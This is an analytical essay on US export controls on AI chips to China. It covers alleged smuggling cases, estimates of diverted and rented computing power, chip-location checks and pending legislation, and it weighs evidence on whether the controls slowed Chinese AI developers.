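In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected with the American server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder, with running such a scheme. They allege that the men arranged for a front company, "Company-1", to order $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips, though it had nowhere to store or run so many machines, and that brokers sent most of them on to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that the alleged scheme also fooled inspectors with non-working replicas that carried manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

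Selling the servers is easy once they are in China, because Chinese law does not forbid it. In 2024, reporters found between 70 and 100 vendors, and one broker described a $120 million order for an appliance maker.

Little of this has been proven in court. Prosecutors specifically trace only $510 million worth of the Supermicro servers to China, in April and May 2025. A plea deal by the company Hao Global covers 1,776 H100s, a tiny fraction of the chips in the public allegations.

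The evidence against Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is less direct. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's own checks of its sites found about 86,000. The missing 50,000 could be in China, but the gap does not prove that they are. The company's history adds to the suspicion. McGuire writes that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, three weeks after BIS barred sales to Chinese-headquartered companies worldwide and four days after a Singapore entity took ownership of it. It had no customers and ended that year with $5.7 million in cash, but later bought billions of dollars of chips.

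On 3 December 2026, senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about Megaspeed and his undisclosed relationship with one of its former executives. Huang said he probably became aware around 2025 that Nvidia chips might be reaching China illegally. He said he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he could not answer for whom his customers sold to. According to McGuire, Huang did not say how many chips went to Megaspeed, which was what the committee most needed to know.

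Estimates of the total have to allow for smuggling that nobody has caught. Epoch AI did this in two ways and blended the results:

- **Diversion.** It listed the publicly alleged cases, worth about 282,000 H100e, and reduced them for claims that might be false or chips that might not have reached China. It then scaled the result up on the assumption that about a quarter of diversion comes to light. This gave 530,000 H100e through 2025.
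- **Resale.** It multiplied the likely number of vendors in China by the likely sales of each, and added an allowance for buyers who import chips themselves. This gave 700,000.

The combined estimate is 660,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It depends most on the assumed detection rate. The evidence for that rate is weak, because it comes partly from research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI considers rates from 10% to 80% plausible.

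Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in a 2025 study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI's figure for the same year is 169,000. Epoch AI modelled its resale estimate on the CNAS study, so the two figures do not independently confirm each other. ChinaTalk also started from the CNAS estimate and reached 452,000 H100 equivalents through 2025. It raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 in response to news of the Supermicro indictment alone.

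Customs records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips on that one route.

### Checking where chips are

If an exported chip could prove its location, inspectors would depend less on paperwork and serial numbers. In the leading proposal, a trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a key stored in its hardware, and the server measures the delay. A signal in optical fibre can travel about 100 kilometres and back in a millisecond, so a reply within 5 milliseconds means the chip is at most 500 kilometres away.

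A smuggler could make a chip in China appear to be in an approved country by relaying the server's messages through that country. The relay adds delay, but the server has to tolerate some delay because ordinary internet speeds vary. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) calculate in *5G CATS* that each millisecond of tolerance can hide about 100 kilometres of relay. Guangzhou is some 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so even a fairly loose check should catch a relay between them. The check would work less well for countries on China's border.

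Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective but note that it gives little information about chips in transit or in warehouses. A chip that stops replying may be in China or switched off. A location check also would not catch a Chinese company renting a chip in a permitted location.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require some safeguard against diversion on exported AI chips within a year of becoming law. The department could require timing checks, but Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that it could instead choose "periodic" on-site audits, which may give smugglers time to prepare. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia staff had privately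 told him they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote, but the legislative history reproduced in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* lists a recorded vote of 42 to 0. The full House had not voted on the bill by June. In November negotiators were considering including it in the annual defence bill, and it was not yet law on 5 December.

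### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia gets their computing power without importing them. BIS decided in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity is not an export (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). Renting was therefore generally lawful through 2025, unless the customer was under sanctions or the work had a forbidden purpose, such as weapons development.

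In March 2025, engineers from a Chinese company flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, The Wall Street Journal reported. They planned to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. The company had earlier rented computing power through a Singapore subsidiary, but the data centre asked it to register in Malaysia to avoid scrutiny, Tom's Hardware reported.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could use about 1 million H100e (range 600,000 to 1.8 million) this way, mostly in South-East Asia. This is its least certain figure, because cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk also doubts that the chips are much use for large-scale training, because of the delay in communicating with China. That seems wrong, because the heavy traffic during training runs between chips in the same data centre, and the engineers in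 Malaysia had found a way to deliver the data.

BIS restricted the practice on 19 November 2026. Exporters need a licence if they know chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China or another country under a US arms embargo. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP.

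The law firm Morrison Foerster notes that operators must add together data centres that work as a single network. The limit also applies if an operator starts renting to Chinese customers after receiving the chips. Operators already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The firm considers BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. A Chinese developer might still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators, though training one large model that way would be hard. To reduce smuggling, the rule also requires licences for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for American companies.

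### The total and the American lead

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's 2.8 million H100e is about 14% of a world total of 20 million. The two figures are compatible, because Epoch AI counts only legally imported chips and Huawei's own:

| Channel | ChinaTalk's estimate (H100e) | 90% range | Counted in Epoch AI's 5%? |
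|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Yes |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Huawei's 701,000 only |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | No |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | No |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | About 1.2 million |

The 1.2 million H100e that both count is just under 6% of the world total. Using Epoch AI's higher smuggling estimate would raise ChinaTalk's total to just over 3 million. A separate ChinaTalk analysis, based on what Chinese models need for training and use, also arrived at about 2.8 million, but the errors are so large that the match may be partly luck.

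Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025. Google alone had about 5 million H100e, more than the top of ChinaTalk's range for all of China. By location, Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China.

The gap was much smaller when the controls began. Nvidia told investors in November 2023 that China and other newly restricted destinations had been providing 20 to 25% of its data-centre revenue. One quarter later, China's share was in the mid-single digits. Chinese companies kept adding chips after that, but the rest of the world added them faster. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, chips sold in 2025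 account for about 60% of all the computing power sold by the end of that year. China could not import H20s for most of 2025. Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of new computing power that year, partly because Nvidia's legal sales had almost stopped.

For training, a country's total number of chips matters less than how many one developer can use together. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China has enough chips to match the largest American training runs if it concentrates them. Those runs used about 100,000 chips at the time, and American companies have since built much larger sites. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

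## Did the controls slow Chinese AI developers, and do the arguments for them hold?

The controls made computing power scarce for Chinese AI developers, and people at most of the leading firms have said so. The firms still built models that trail the best American ones by months. Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls, so supporters and critics of the policy can cite the same facts.

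### DeepSeek's two models

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million.

This figure covers only V3's final training run, though many people took it for the cost of developing the model. The report excludes earlier research and trial runs. Because the figure is an assumed rental cost, it also leaves out salaries and the price of the cluster.

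V3 is a "mixture of experts", a model made of many specialised parts. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, which greatly reduces the arithmetic. DeepSeek saved more computing time by doing most of the arithmetic on 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles a chip's speed. But 8 bits cover a narrow range, so one unusually large value can force the rest to be rounded away. To limit this, DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale and kept the most sensitive steps at higher precision. In trials, the model's training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version's.

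The experts are on different servers, and moving data between them initially took about as long as the arithmetic. DeepSeek sent each token to at most four servers and scheduled the work so that chips processed one batch while sending data for another, which eliminated nearly all the waiting. Only part of this engineering was a response to the export rules, because Nvidia had slowed the H800's links inside a server, while traffic between servers used a separate network that H100 owners also use.

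R1, released in January 2025, is V3 with extra training in reasoning. In the main stage, the model generated 16 answers to each maths or coding problem, a program checked them, and training reinforced the better ones. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the extra training took 147,000 chip-hours on 512 H800s and added $294,000 to the cost of V3. R1 scored 79.8% on a US high-school maths competition, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, but did worse than o1 on factual questions.

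Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January. Critics argued that R1 showed the controls had failed, because a Chinese company had nearly matched OpenAI with chips designed to be less capable. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, called the chip policy largely a failure "since day one".

Defenders of the controls correctly replied that DeepSeek had used chips the 2022 rule allowed, so V3 was little evidence of how well the stricter 2023 rule worked. The 2,048 chips it used were less than 2% of the H800s that Chinese companies had lawfully bought. But this defence also means that the first rule did little to hold back training, and that Chinese models should have fallen further behind as the older chips aged.

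### Signs of scarcity

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. After R1's release, DeepSeek had to restrict access for paying developers. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, infers in *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that DeepSeek lacked the chips to serve them. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed its next model after failing to train it on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei engineers. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference.

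Other companies described similar pressure:

- **Tencent** said in May 2025 that it had enough chips to train several more generations of models. In November it said it would spend less than planned that year because of chip supply.
- **Alibaba's** Justin Lin, who led work on its Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of the team's computing power, leaving little for research.
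- **Moonshot**, which makes the Kimi models, said in November 2025 that it trained on H800s and had fewer chips than its American rivals.
- **Zhipu** could not lawfully buy even the H20. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) reports that it built its GLM-5 model entirely on Chinese chips, so DeepSeek's trouble with Ascend did not mean that Chinese chips were useless for the purpose.

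Chinese developers also used much less computing power per model. Epoch AI estimates that V3, Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-4.6 and Alibaba's 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 each took between 3 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations to train. Its more speculative estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 are 6.6 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^26.

Many Chinese firms published their models' weights, which let other companies run the models on their own chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) measures how often programmers copied open language-model projects to build on them. Around major US policy events, copying rose by 0.143 copies per project per week among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones. Chinese research also shifted towards techniques that save computing power. These are correlations, and ChatGPT's release seven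 weeks after the October 2022 rule gave developers a new reason to work on language models.

However, Miller cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may have been idle, partly because state-owned companies had built data centres and run them badly. China could therefore have had idle chips while its best developers were short of them.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

The best estimate is that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven or eight months. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds an average gap of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The series does not go back to 2022, so it can't be used to measure the lag before the controls.

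The index suggests that Chinese developers kept up well in early 2025 and then slipped. Alibaba's July release of Qwen3 matched Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March. But the main Chinese releases from July to December all scored about 145, while the best American score rose from about 147 to 154. The gap at the end of the year was larger than the scores' margins of error, which are roughly three points either way. Defenders of the controls would have predicted this widening gap, but the evidence for it covers only six months.

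In April 2026 the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put the model eight months behind the American frontier, level with GPT-5. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked only two months behind. Some of CAISI's tests were not public, so developers could not have prepared for them. On one of these, which involves rewriting software in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 78%. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, but it chose its tests before seeing the results.

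Other measures from 2026 give shorter lags. According to Epoch AI, the best models with published weights, many of them Chinese, were on average four months behind the best closed models early in the year. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that these models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity in October.

Percentages can make the gap look even smaller. Caixin Global (2026) reports a gap of 2.7% from Stanford University's AI Index, and *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's June figure of 6%. These figures depend heavily on how hard the tests are. On the three maths tests CAISI used, V4 scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%, but these scores are little evidence of how the models compare on harder work.

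The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without reasoning training improved by 6 points a year. A seven-month lag equals about 3.5 points at the slower rate and 8 at the faster one.

### Why the lag does not settle the question

Measuring the effect of the controls would require comparing Chinese developers with how they would have done under free trade in chips. American companies had more money and an established lead, so Chinese models might have trailed even without the controls. A short lag doesn't show that chips are unimportant, because Chinese companies obtained many of them by smuggling and renting abroad.

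Followers also have an easier job than leaders because they can read published research and use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what Chinese developers could do with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States, including smuggled chips and distillation. Chinese models could stay close behind as long as there is an American model to copy, so the lag would be weak evidence of whether China could take the lead.

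Sudden changes in supply are better evidence. In November 2026 the United States restricted the renting of chips abroad. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, but expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Tencent said the same month that its next model would be late, and Alibaba forecast slower cloud growth until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models' lag could grow to nine months.

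These reports are the clearest sign so far that access to chips affects the pace of Chinese development. But they are partly forecasts from companies with a reason to complain. American developers were cracking down on distillation at the same time, so it will be hard to separate the two effects.

### The case for controlling chips

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that governments can control computing power more easily than AI's other two inputs, data and algorithms. Large data centres are detectable because they need so many chips and so much electricity. Sellers can withhold chips because they are physical objects, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. Chips can also be counted, and only a few companies can make them or the machines used to produce them.

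China's experience supports some of these arguments better than others. The small number of suppliers made the controls possible and still limits Huawei's output. The smuggling cases show that a large data centre is much easier to detect than a crate of servers. A company barred from owning chips can still rent them.

The argument for the controls can hold even if China builds good models. Chatham House says that chip controls alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI, and a defender of the controls can agree. A developer needs chips to train its best model, run the experiments that lead to the next one, and serve its users. V3's final training run used 2,048 chips for two months. Serving hundreds of millions of people, or running thousands of AI agents on research, takes far more. Justin Lin's complaint and DeepSeek's restrictions on access are examples of a shortage of chips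 for research and for serving users, which benchmark scores would not show.

The hardware gap may also be growing. The Hudson Institute calculates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. Huawei can make up some of the difference by connecting more chips, but only if it can manufacture them.

### Objections and replies

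**Critics say the controls send Nvidia's Chinese customers and revenue to Huawei.** Jensen Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, giving Huawei the customers and revenue to improve. Losing Nvidia as a competitor surely helped Huawei. But Huawei's main problem has been making enough chips, and extra revenue does not let it buy the best chipmaking machines. Beijing also turned away most of the chips that Washington offered from mid-2025, so lifting the controls would not have restored Nvidia's old position.

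Selling more chips to China would also have had a drawback. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) concludes that H200 sales help Chinese developers make up for their shortage of computing power in the short term.

**The controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency.** The Washington think tank FDD (2025) replies that China's state-funded chip drive dates from 2014. The controls therefore did not start the drive, but they could still have accelerated it. They gave Chinese technology companies, which had preferred Nvidia, a reason to buy from Huawei, and the government greatly enlarged its chip fund in 2024.

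The controls on chipmaking equipment have the opposite effect. Miller argues that SMIC would have received its first extreme ultraviolet machine in 2019 if the United States had not intervened. He thinks that with more of these machines, SMIC could have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips. So the objection is strong if the United States restricts only chips, but much weaker if it also restricts equipment.

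**Efficiency gains defeat the controls.** Epoch AI estimates that xAI used almost 90 times as much computing power to train Grok 3 as DeepSeek used for R1, yet the two models score nearly the same on Epoch AI's index. The comparison favors DeepSeek, because R1 had reasoning training and the version of Grok 3 that Epoch AI tested did not. It still shows that a good method can make up for a very large shortage of chips.

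The usual reply is that efficiency helps everyone, since DeepSeek published its methods and a company with ten times as many chips can use them too. That is persuasive if the aim is to keep a lead, but less so if it is to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach, because the number of chips needed for any fixed ability keeps falling. The controls might delay such abilities but cannot prevent them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which Zhipu's GLM 5.3 produced working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

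In July 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, still lagged behind the top US models in cyberattack ability. British and American government testers gave it 32.2%, while the top US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

**The controls harden the rivalry.** Paul Triolo and the technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin argued in MIT Technology Review in January 2025 that treating AI as a race that one country must win makes both the US and China less safe. On this view, the controls convince Beijing that Washington wants to hold China back, which makes cooperation on safety harder. China's rare-earth restrictions are good evidence that the controls provoke retaliation.

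The evidence that the controls prevent safety agreements is weaker. In November 2024, two years after the first rule, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. But that was a modest commitment, and a limit on AI development would require much more trust.

Some people favour the controls because they want AI development to slow down. If China is well behind and cannot easily catch up, American companies can slow down without a treaty and still stay ahead. tilmanr and Schaeffer therefore ask how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. But the controls could make a treaty harder to verify, because inspectors can estimate China's computing power more easily when it buys chips from Nvidia than when it makes its own.

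### Has AI progress levelled off?

In February 2026 Brookings argued that strict controls make sense mainly if superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at all mental tasks, is close. In that case, delaying China by a few years could give the United States a permanent advantage. But Brookings thought progress had levelled off and leading models were becoming interchangeable, so blocking chip sales would deprive American companies of a large market for little gain.

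Progress has not levelled off. The best score on Epoch AI's index was 154 at the end of 2025. Bogaart and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026, a gain of 20 points in a year, compared with a trend of 14 points a year since 2024. Brookings was right that just making models larger was bringing smaller gains, but developers found other ways to improve them, including training in reasoning. By December, the debate in Washington was about AI that speeds up its own development. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* places this at the centre of the dispute over controls.

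Rapid AI progress removes Brookings's main reason for loosening the controls, which depended on a plateau. It does not prove that superintelligence is near, or that the controls would delay China long enough to matter. Brookings's other argument, about the lost Chinese market, could hold without a plateau, but only if China wants to buy the chips.
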